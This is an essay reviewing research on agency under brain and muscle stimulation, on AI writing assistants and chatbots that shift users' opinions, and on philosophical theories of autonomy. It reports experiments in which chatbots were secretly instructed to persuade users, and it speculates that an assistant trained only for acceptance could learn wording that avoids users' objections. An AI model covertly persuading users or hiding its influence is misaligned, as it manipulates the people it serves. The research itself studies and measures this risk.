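In *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024) tested whether a device's action feels more like a person's own doing when their brain activity triggers it than when a clock does. Ten people tapped a screen whenever they felt the urge. EEG electrodes detected the readiness potential, the build-up of brain activity before a voluntary movement, and the system then stimulated the finger.

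People reported more control than when the machine moved them at arbitrary times, but much less than when they tapped unaided. In interviews, several said the stimulation had seemed random. "I think it was coincidence when stimulation occurred," one participant said. Another felt excluded from the decision to tap and tried to resist. A few said that three or four times, the stimulation came exactly when they wanted to move.

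The system often misread the EEG, so some of the stimulation was probably badly timed. Even so, the participants' brain activity triggered the stimulation, and they could not tell that it did. People apparently judge whether a movement is their own by whether it happens when they expect it, as the comparator model would predict.

Studies of intentional binding have not settled how much agency these devices preserve. Gehrke and colleagues found about as much binding when the machine moved people as when they moved themselves. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) used binding to look for the best moment to stimulate people who released a switch and pressed it again. They tested six delays with 17 people, and only the 20-millisecond delay produced a significant shift in when participants thought they had pressed the switch.

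This is weak support for the 20-millisecond delay. One positive result in six tests could easily be chance, and the shift was also absent in the comparison condition, where people pressed the switch unaided. When the same people rated their agency directly, stimulation lowered their ratings at every delay. In a later test with 10 people, stimulation at 20 milliseconds made the press faster without significantly lowering the ratings, but a test that small could easily miss a real drop.

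The effects of stimulation can also last after it ends. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, trained people with pre-emptive stimulation and then removed the device. Participants reacted 8 milliseconds faster than before. The gain is tiny, and they had agreed to the training, but it remained when there was no longer a device for them to notice.

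### An urge without a movement

Brain stimulation can produce an urge to move as well as a movement. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area in 13 people with epilepsy through temporary electrodes on the surface of the brain. At some sites, patients felt an urge to move a particular body part, or felt that it was about to move, although it stayed still. A stronger current at the same site could produce a movement.

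In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients want to move a hand, a foot or their lips. When the surgeon increased the current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. One asked, "I moved my mouth, I talked, what did I say?" Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move their limbs or mouth, but they firmly denied having moved.

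Some of these patients felt that they had moved when they hadn't, and others moved without being aware of it, which is different from misjudging a small delay or a machine's share of the work. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* suggests that the stronger parietal current also affected connected areas, which would mean that the feeling of having moved depends on several regions working together. The results also fit the comparator model. If the current started the prediction but not the movement, a patient could feel that they had moved.

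It is less clear whether the patients took the urges to be their own. They described wanting to move, but they knew a surgeon was stimulating their brains and asking what they felt. Nobody tested what they would have thought of the same urges at home. Most people would act on an urge as ordinary as licking their lips without wondering where it came from, though they would find it easier to question an urge to do something out of character.

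A brief urge to move is also very different from a motive. Penfield wrote that he had found no place in the cortex where stimulation made a patient believe or decide something. Delgado thought it very unlikely that he could make an animal carry out a planned sequence, such as opening a gate, although he could produce feelings that gave it a reason to act. When a current raised the hind leg of one of his cats, the cat kept purring. When the experimenters held the leg down, the cat stopped purring and struggled to get free, which Delgado took as a sign that the current had also made it want to lift the leg.

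### Deep brain stimulation and mood

Most of the evidence on whether stimulation can change lasting motives comes from deep brain stimulation. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. The generator sends pulses day and night. Doctors use the treatment mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and much less often for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and depression. Lozano and colleagues estimated in 2019 that more than 160,000 people had received it. That is over a thousand times the number of people with an implanted BCI.

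*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (2014) discusses a 1963 experiment in which Robert Heath's group at Tulane University implanted electrodes in eight parts of a 35-year-old man's brain. The researchers gave him a lever and a button that delivered current to areas they had labelled "rewarding" or "aversive", then changed which area each control stimulated. Although the man decided when to press, the experimenters controlled what made pressing attractive. The paper treats this as a clear case of mind control and distinguishes it from present practice.

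Modern treatment can still change a mood by accident. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they switched on an electrode contact just below the intended target, she began to cry within seconds and said she was fed up with life. The despair lifted less than 90 seconds after they switched it off. She talked about her life, as anyone with depression would, and nothing in the feeling itself showed that it came from an electrode. Her doctors could identify the cause because the change was sudden and they had just switched on the contact.

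### Impulses and tastes

Stimulation can change how people choose. In 2007, Frank and colleagues tested Parkinson's patients with their stimulators on and off. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good, but the patients sped up when stimulation was on. The researchers had to measure response times to find this, and a patient who decides a little too quickly has no obvious reason to suspect the device.

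Medication may also cause impulsive behaviour in these patients. In a 2010 study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease, Weintraub and colleagues found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating in 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, a common type of drug, and 7% of those who were not. Many patients can reduce their medication after surgery, so their impulse control may improve even if the stimulation itself makes them hastier.

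In a case that Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004, the stimulator clearly made a 62-year-old Dutch man manic, and he ran up serious debts. Adjusting the stimulation ended the mania but left him so disabled by Parkinson's disease that he was confined to bed. Doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulation was off. Knowing how it would affect him, he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than be unable to move.

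Mantione and colleagues described a happier change in 2014. A man who received brain stimulation for severe OCD had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs for decades without caring much about music. Some months after treatment began, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and was soon listening to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He knew that he loved Johnny Cash, but he could not observe the stimulator's contribution, which became apparent only when it stopped. This is a single case, and musical tastes can change without stimulation, but the return of his old tastes makes coincidence less likely.

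### Stimulation that adjusts itself

A conventional stimulator keeps the settings a doctor gives it. An adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulator measures brain activity and adjusts its own output. In Parkinson's disease, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second tends to be stronger when patients are stiff and slow. An adaptive device increases the current as that rhythm strengthens and reduces it as the rhythm weakens.

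The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. There is much less evidence for adaptive stimulation in psychiatry. In 2021 Scangos and colleagues reported on one woman with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with short bursts of stimulation.

The Parkinson's device responds to a signal related to movement, so any effect on mood would be a side effect. A device for depression responds to signs of low mood and is meant to improve it. Suppose a woman with such an implant gets a call from a friend and feels better. The call may have cheered her up, the device may have responded to her low mood a minute earlier, or both may have helped. With a conventional stimulator, she could at least ask whether she had changed since her last appointment, but an adaptive one may change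 its output many times a day.

Some people with conventional stimulators already struggle to tell whether the device is influencing their behavior. In 2016, the neurologist Eran Klein and his colleagues published interviews with 15 people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or OCD. One man, who had used a stimulator for seven years, sometimes said things he later thought inappropriate. He wondered whether the cause was the device, his depression or something deeper in himself. He said the distinction had blurred until he was "not sure, frankly, who I am".

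His uncertainty was reasonable. He had noticed the behaviour and knew about the device, but still could not connect the two. Interviews like these show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and people who volunteer for them may have thought about it more than most.

### Does stimulation change personality?

Ethicists have written a great deal about whether deep brain stimulation changes who people are. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that this work went far beyond the evidence. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many theoretical discussions of changes to personality, identity and autonomy, but very few first-hand studies of patients. They did not claim that such changes never happen, and they asked for better ways to measure them.

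Snoek and colleagues replied in 2019 that a shortage of studies does not show the concern is exaggerated. Interviews, clinical reports and philosophical work appear in different journals and use different terms, so a literature search can miss relevant evidence. They thought Gilbert and colleagues had instead shown how hard the subject is to study.

There are too few good studies to say how often stimulation changes personality, but several cases are too clear to dismiss. Gilbert himself had published interviews with patients who felt estranged from themselves after surgery. Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease in 2006 and found that about two thirds had some similar difficulty, including one who said "I feel like a machine," even though their movement had improved.

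But other patients say that treatment gave them back their true selves. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD who had received deep brain stimulation. Some thought the illness had hidden who they really were, and felt more like themselves once it eased. It was the illness that had made them feel controlled from outside, which is understandable if someone has spent years checking locks and washing their hands against their will.

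None of these interviews can isolate the effect of the stimulation. The disease progresses, drug doses change, and someone who has been ill for twenty years has to get used to being well. A marriage may suffer because one partner no longer needs care. Personality questionnaires completed before and after surgery have the same problem unless a comparison group completes them too. They also depend on the patient's own judgement, which the stimulation may have affected.

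Patients can also feel more like themselves, and welcome the change, without being able to tell which of their feelings depend on the device. The man who loved Johnny Cash could have said sincerely that the music suited him. Whether a desire that began with an electrode can be someone's own is a separate question for theories of autonomy, and many patients would say it can.

### When do people notice?

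People quickly notice stimulation that works against a clear aim, as with the reversed cursors and hand movements. But when stimulation produced the tap someone was about to make anyway, they sometimes noticed nothing.

A change in mood or taste seldom contradicts a person's aims as plainly as an unintended movement does, because people can't predict how cheerful they will be or which singer they will like as exactly as the brain predicts where an arm will go. If the change is gradual, they can compare it only with their memory of how they used to feel, and their present mood can affect that memory. A spouse may be the first to notice.

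A sudden change is easier to trace to the device, particularly when it follows a visible adjustment. In 2012, Synofzik and colleagues described a man whose doctors tried different settings of a stimulator for OCD and anxiety. He became intensely happy at the higher settings, knew that the device was responsible, and later asked for a little more. If the same happiness had developed slowly at home, he might have attributed it to his job or the weather.

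Switching the stimulator off can reveal its effect, ideally when neither the patient nor the interviewer knows whether it is on. The test works best for effects that fade quickly, like the despair that lifted within 90 seconds, and less well for habits, debts or friendships that began under stimulation, because those remain after the current stops. It is also hard on patients who depend on the device to move or to keep severe depression away, so most will never have a long period without stimulation to compare with their present lives.

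## Do people notice when AI systems shape their opinions and decisions?

The influence of ordinary AI software is much easier to measure than a brain stimulator's, because researchers can give an AI system to thousands of people, withhold it from thousands of others and compare what the two groups think afterwards. It also matters to far more people, since only about a hundred have an implanted BCI, while hundreds of millions talk to a chatbot each week, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

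Whether the AI changed someone's choice, whether the person noticed, and whether noticing protected them are separate questions. People can notice an influence and accept it because the argument was good, or try to resist it and still change their minds.

### A writing assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw grey text continuing their sentences whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The text came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had instructed to praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

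People whose AI writing assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it was good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The assistant shifted their opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and an assistant that criticized social media shifted opinion by 0.19 in the other direction. Participants did more than accept suggestions to finish sooner. They wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and the assistant also affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing.

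Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About 20% of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their earlier opinions only after the writing task, and those answers also leaned slightly towards the assistant's side. Some participants may have misremembered what they used to think, which would have made it harder for them to notice that their opinion had changed.

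Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on a total of 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote an essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete.

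The people with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. That finding is less certain than the main result because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have differed from the rest to begin with.

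The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people, who weeks later each wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned liberal on two topics and conservative on the other two, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The opinions of people who saw the suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of unaided writers did not change.

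About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. They could see that a machine was making suggestions, but they missed its slant and its effect on them. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 studies, told AIhub in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

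Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they wrote, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. They may also infer their opinion from their essay, much as people who accept a swapped photograph later come to prefer that face. The weaker effect of the list suggests that seeing the arguments is only part of the explanation. But people saw the list before writing and the suggestions while writing, so the two differed in timing as well as in how actively people used them. Neither experiment tested how long the shift lasted.

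### When does a warning help?

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue with people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about half, or two points on a 100-point scale. It made no clear difference whether people were also told which side the chatbot would take.

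DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more pointed warning, which suggested that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party. They had ChatGPT challenge 2,144 Americans about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and participants who received it wrote more and argued back more. It also helped them keep a belief that was probably wrong.

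A label that only says who wrote a message doesn't seem to change how persuasive it is. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on policy messages with more than 1,500 Americans, in which such labels had no effect on persuasion even though most participants believed the labels.

The difference may be that a warning about motives gives people a reason to argue back, which they can do in a conversation but not when an assistant is finishing their own sentences. This is only a guess, because these experiments did not compare the same warning in both settings. The autocomplete experiment also divided 1,097 people among four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

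People may also miss an AI's influence because they are looking only for bad suggestions. Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one is now thinking about a different problem. A scientist who asks a chatbot to criticise a grant proposal can reject every proposed change and still spend the afternoon on the weakness it pointed out. Requarth cites an experiment in which misleading listing prices influenced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly said they had relied on their professional judgement.

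### Feeling influenced and moving anyway

Personalised advice can influence people without being hidden. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence supported more than one sensible order. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI that argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again.

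For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age, income and values. This tailoring did not change the evidence or the recommended ranking. Of those who received the tailored arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others.

Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between a participant's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places apart the two rankings put each company. Someone who ranked the companies B, A, C when the AI's ranking was A, B, C had a distance of 2, and the maximum was 4. The conversation reduced the distance by an average of 1.48 with tailored arguments and 0.98 without. Adapting the AI's style to the participant's personality had no clear effect on this reduction.

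People who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced than the others did (an average of 5.20 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale), and on average they were right. They did not trust the AI more or consider its ranking more correct. Those who disagreed with the AI most at the start moved furthest towards it, although they were the least likely to think it was right. They had the most room to move, but that does not explain why they moved towards advice they rated lower.

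Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that noticing was useless, because it did not vary whether people noticed. Participants might have moved even further if they had been unaware. They also had little reason to resist, since no ranking was wrong and no money was at stake. The AI reminded them throughout the conversation that the decision was theirs, which was true, and someone who found its argument relevant could reasonably have taken the advice.

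People may also notice each time they change an answer to match an AI's without noticing that the AI is biased. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI biased in one direction. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. They knew each time that they were changing their answer, but people can't tell from one disagreement that an AI usually errs in the same direction.

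### A prediction that nobody made

An AI can influence a choice without suggesting anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's paradox. Each participant could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants did not know the prediction, but they knew that the contents could no longer change.

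Taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. But someone who thought the AI could predict them might expect to find Box B empty if they took both. In the second experiment, between 42% and 45% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed a random process had filled the box.

That could be a reasonable choice if the AI were accurate enough. Suppose a participant treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and believes that it is right with probability p. The expected payments are

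Box B alone: 3p

both boxes: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

Taking Box B alone has a higher expected payoff only if the AI's predictions are right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, which gives an expected $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both boxes. People who gave up the dollar by taking only Box B did not rate the AI's accuracy clearly higher than other participants did, so a high opinion of the AI doesn't fully explain their choice.

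No AI actually made predictions in Naito and Shirado's experiment. When the supposed AI predicted "both boxes" five times in a row, regardless of what people chose, 31% still took only Box B in the last round. When participants read about everyday situations such as a job interview, belief in a human expert's predictions had a somewhat larger effect than belief in an AI's, so this influence isn't unique to AI.

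Naito and Shirado suggest that a prediction may shape people's decisions without their awareness, but they did not test this. Many of those who took only Box B mentioned the prediction when they explained their choice. They knew what had influenced them, but they wrongly believed that an AI had made a prediction about them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments exposed people directly to the AI's influence. In everyday use, a chatbot would need a suitable moment to influence someone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject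 fitted naturally into the conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500. This was too little to distinguish from no effect. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

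Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and a little less willing to keep using it. Measured in standard deviations, the covert instruction raised suspicion more than it changed opinions. People who had the open conversation were far more likely to recognise an attempt to persuade them, but the conversation still changed their minds.

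Other research confirms that open persuasion by AI is powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British political issues. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7p. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

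The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were poor at judging whether the claims were true. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Someone can therefore know that an AI is trying to persuade them and still not know which of its arguments to reject.

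### Why the results differ

The autocomplete experiments suggest that hidden influence works, but the eight-week experiment suggests that it hardly does. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment before the eight weeks began, which helps to explain the difference. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to be positive about the topic with some people and balanced with others.

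| Experiment | How people encountered the AI's view | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggestions while writing about social media | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | A slanted chatbot in a conversation they were paid to have | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Occasional remarks over eight weeks | 0.03 |
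| Velez and colleagues, open | One conversation arguing against their view | 0.36 |

The first two rows cover the same topic and show similar effects, although people wrote a post in one experiment and had a chat in the other. The researchers made sure that people spent time on the topic in both. The effects are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different questions and comparison groups, but they suggest that a hidden slant can be quite effective once someone is thinking about the topic.

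People in the eight-week experiment rarely encountered the persuasion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. The instruction to persuade raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached. This is still small, so low exposure only partly explains the small average effect.

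The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. Repeated passing remarks may not have the same effect as a discussion. Writing an essay with autocomplete is different because the suggestions arrive while the person has to take a position and find reasons for it.

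The timing of the survey probably also matters. Participants in the open conversation answered immediately afterwards, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect, 0.10, among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey. The autocomplete experiments also asked for opinions soon after the writing task, so their half-point shift might have faded with time.

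The topic affects how often an AI has a chance to persuade people. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about work and money. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in one week of September 2026. A company that wanted to sway voters covertly would have few chances, though a writing assistant used by people who already write about politics would have many more.

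### Choosing what people see

Recommender systems, which rank the videos, news stories or products a person sees, influence people by selecting their options. A user may know why they clicked on a story without knowing which stories the system left out.

Suppose a woman opens one in ten of the stories she sees, whatever the subject. If 20 of every 100 stories in her feed are about crime, two of the ten she reads will be about crime. If the system raises the number to 60, six will be. Her tastes have not changed, and she chose every story herself, but she may come to think that crime is more common. To detect the change, she would need to compare her feed with another one, because examining her reasons for each click would not reveal it.

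The eight-week experiment provides some evidence that selection works. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested conversation topics on the home page. Within three weeks, the share rose to 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Users could still discuss whatever they liked, but the platform made some subjects easier to start discussing.

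Recommendations can also change people's judgements more directly. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for men and women, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. Stereotyped recommendations made their choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The effect appeared whether or not the system explained its recommendations. The task was short and people could see the recommendations, so it is weak evidence about the effects of using a feed for years.

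A real recommender also learns from its users. If the woman opens more crime stories because she sees more of them, the system may treat those clicks as evidence that she likes such stories and show her even more. After a few months, neither she nor the company may be able to tell how much of her interest was there at the start.

### If the system could also read brain signals

None of these experiments combined persuasion with brain recording, so the effect of combining them can only be inferred. Current devices cannot read a person's political opinions, but a persuasive system might not need to know them. An assistant could use an EEG headset that estimates alertness to time its suggestions, for example by waiting until the user was tired. That would help only if tired people were easier to persuade in this way, which none of these experiments tested.

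Believing that a machine can read their brain could also affect people's choices, regardless of what the machine can do. Naito and Shirado's participants gave up money because of a prediction falsely attributed to an AI. Hardly any players in Villa and colleagues' card game completely disbelieved in the brain-reading AI, which was fictitious. If a headset predicted that its wearer was about to choose the cheaper of two flights, some wearers might accept that as a fact about themselves and stop considering the other flight.

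The largest change from a brain-computer interface would probably be that a writing assistant could learn from the brain's response to errors. An ordinary assistant can record whether someone accepted a suggestion, but not whether they hesitated because it felt slightly wrong. The brain's response might reveal some of that hesitation. A designer could use the signal to have the assistant ask, "Is this what you meant?" But if the designer trained the assistant only to get its suggestions accepted, it could learn to favour wording that produced no such response. It would then get better at avoiding objections, even if nobody had set out to hide its influence. Both uses depend on the brain producing a detectable signal when a suggestion is only slightly off, but the known response follows plainly incorrect actions.

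## What makes a choice one's own if a machine helped to cause it?

Every choice has causes outside the person who makes it. A woman may become a doctor because her aunt was one, because a teacher praised her work in biology and because the local university had a place. Nobody would say that medicine was not her own choice. If outside causes were enough to disqualify a choice, people would never make their own choices, and the influence of a chatbot or a brain implant would be no more disqualifying than that of a relative.

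A machine's involvement therefore can't settle the question by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) separates influences that merely play a part in how people govern themselves from those that make "a mockery of our authority" to do so. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction can undermine autonomy, but they disagree about why. This disagreement matters because an interface that reorders a list of options is nothing like brainwashing, so how we judge it depends on which explanation we accept.

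### Approving of what one wants

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in 1971. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting not to want it. They can also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's example is an addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not move him to take it. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote his remark that such a man can meaningfully call the craving "a force other than his own". Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

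On this view, a desire belongs to someone who approves of it on reflection, wherever it came from. The man who began to love Johnny Cash during brain stimulation was happy with his new taste, so it was his. Someone with OCD who washes their hands while wishing they could stop is acting on a desire that is not theirs. Many patients describe their own experience in similar terms, which counts in the theory's favour. But on a strict version, an addict who does not object to his addiction also governs himself, even if he could not stop.

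The bigger difficulty is that a machine able to produce a desire might also be able to produce the person's approval of it. Asking whether the person approves of that approval doesn't help, because the machine could have produced this second approval too.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, retell Alfred Mele's story of Sally, one of the gentlest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and installs those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing. They leave her memory alone, so she wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

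Sally fully approves of her desire, yet most people would hesitate to call it her own. On Frankfurt's account, it is. He accepted this kind of implication, writing in 1988 that a choice's autonomy does not depend on how the conditions that led to it arose. His position is consistent, but it would make a thorough manipulator less objectionable than a clumsy one. If the psychologists had installed the desire without the approval, Sally would have been horrified, and Frankfurt could have said that the desire was not hers. Dworkin tried to avoid this result by requiring that the person's reflection not be distorted by manipulation or deception. But applying that condition requires finding out how the approval came about.

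### How the desire arose

John Christman and Mele both hold that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how it arose. For Christman, roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not reject it on learning how they came to have it. For example, someone who wants a car because of a glowing review may stop wanting it when they find out that the manufacturer wrote the review.

Mele focuses on whether the process that gave a person their values bypassed their capacity to assess and control those values. In his story, Chuck had mixed feelings about cruelty when he was young and deliberately set out to get rid of his doubts. The altered Sally has the same values as Chuck and can reason about them equally well, but she had no say in acquiring them. Mele's theory gives a reason to treat the two differently, and Frankfurt's does not.

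Judging values by their origins also raises a problem. Nobody chooses their earliest values, because a small child has no means of assessing them. If bypassing a person's judgment always kept a value from being their own, nothing that people later built on their childhood values would be theirs either. Defenders of the view can reply that a good upbringing gives children the ability to question what they have learned, while the psychologists took Sally's old values away before she could use them to object. This seems right, but it makes the difference between upbringing and manipulation a matter of degree.

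Adults also change in ways they neither planned nor controlled. Some new parents and religious converts come to care about entirely different things, but few think their new values belong to somebody else. Christman's test is difficult to apply to them because it is unclear whether the person before or after the change should answer it. The altered Sally might be delighted to learn what the psychologists did. The old Sally would have been appalled, but a contented father's younger self might also have been appalled by how he now spends his time. An interface that slowly changed someone's values would raise the same problem, because it would also change the person who has to answer. Whether a large enough change would make them a different person is a separate question.

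### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a test that relies less on the person's opinion of themselves and more on the process that led to the choice. That process must let the person recognise a sensible range of reasons for acting differently, and there must be at least one possible situation in which they would act on such a reason. A man who takes the train because an app suggested it passes if he would have driven during a rail strike, while a gambler who would keep betting even if the casino were on fire fails.

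This test is practical because an outsider could vary the reasons and see whether the choice changes. But the altered Sally would probably pass. She kills George only because she thinks she can get away with it, so she would presumably have held back if a police officer had been standing at the door. That would show that she is thinking sensibly about how to get what she wants, but not where the want came from. Fischer and Ravizza do add a condition about history, that the person must have come to accept responsibility for acting on that kind of process.

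The test can also miss an influence that controls what information a person gets without changing how they reason. The woman whose feed was full of crime stories may reason well about how dangerous her city is. She would change her mind if she saw better evidence, but the feed makes her less likely to see any.

### Support from other people and from tools

Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and others have argued that autonomy depends partly on relationships, whereas the theories discussed so far are about a person more or less in isolation. People learn to form their own views by having others take those views seriously. Someone whose family has always ridiculed her opinions may reason well and still not trust her conclusions enough to act on them.

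On this approach, dependence need not threaten autonomy. A woman who needs a speech implant to argue with her doctors governs her life better with it. *AI-Supported Brain–Computer Interfaces and the Emergence of 'Cyberbilities'*, a chapter by Essmann and Mueller, quotes the philosopher Walter Glannon's view that BCIs "do not supplant, but supplement the agent's mental states". Essmann and Mueller think this describes a tool that remains subordinate to its user's intentions, and doubt that it suits a device that acts on the brain, where intentions begin. Glannon's description fits NEO's robotic glove well, but fits a closed-loop stimulator for depression much less well.

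Relational theories also draw attention to gradual damage that no single choice would reveal. If an assistant always finished a man's sentences for him, he might come to doubt that he could finish them himself, even if every suggestion was good.

Critics worry that relational theories take autonomy away from the people who most need others to respect it. A woman who grew up in a home that taught her to defer to men may have little confidence in her judgement. If her low self-trust means that her choices are not her own, her relatives have an excuse to make them for her. Disabled people have often had to fight the assumption that their choices are not their own. It seems better to use these theories to decide what support people should have, and to be very cautious about using them to declare that a particular choice doesn't count.

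### The four-case argument

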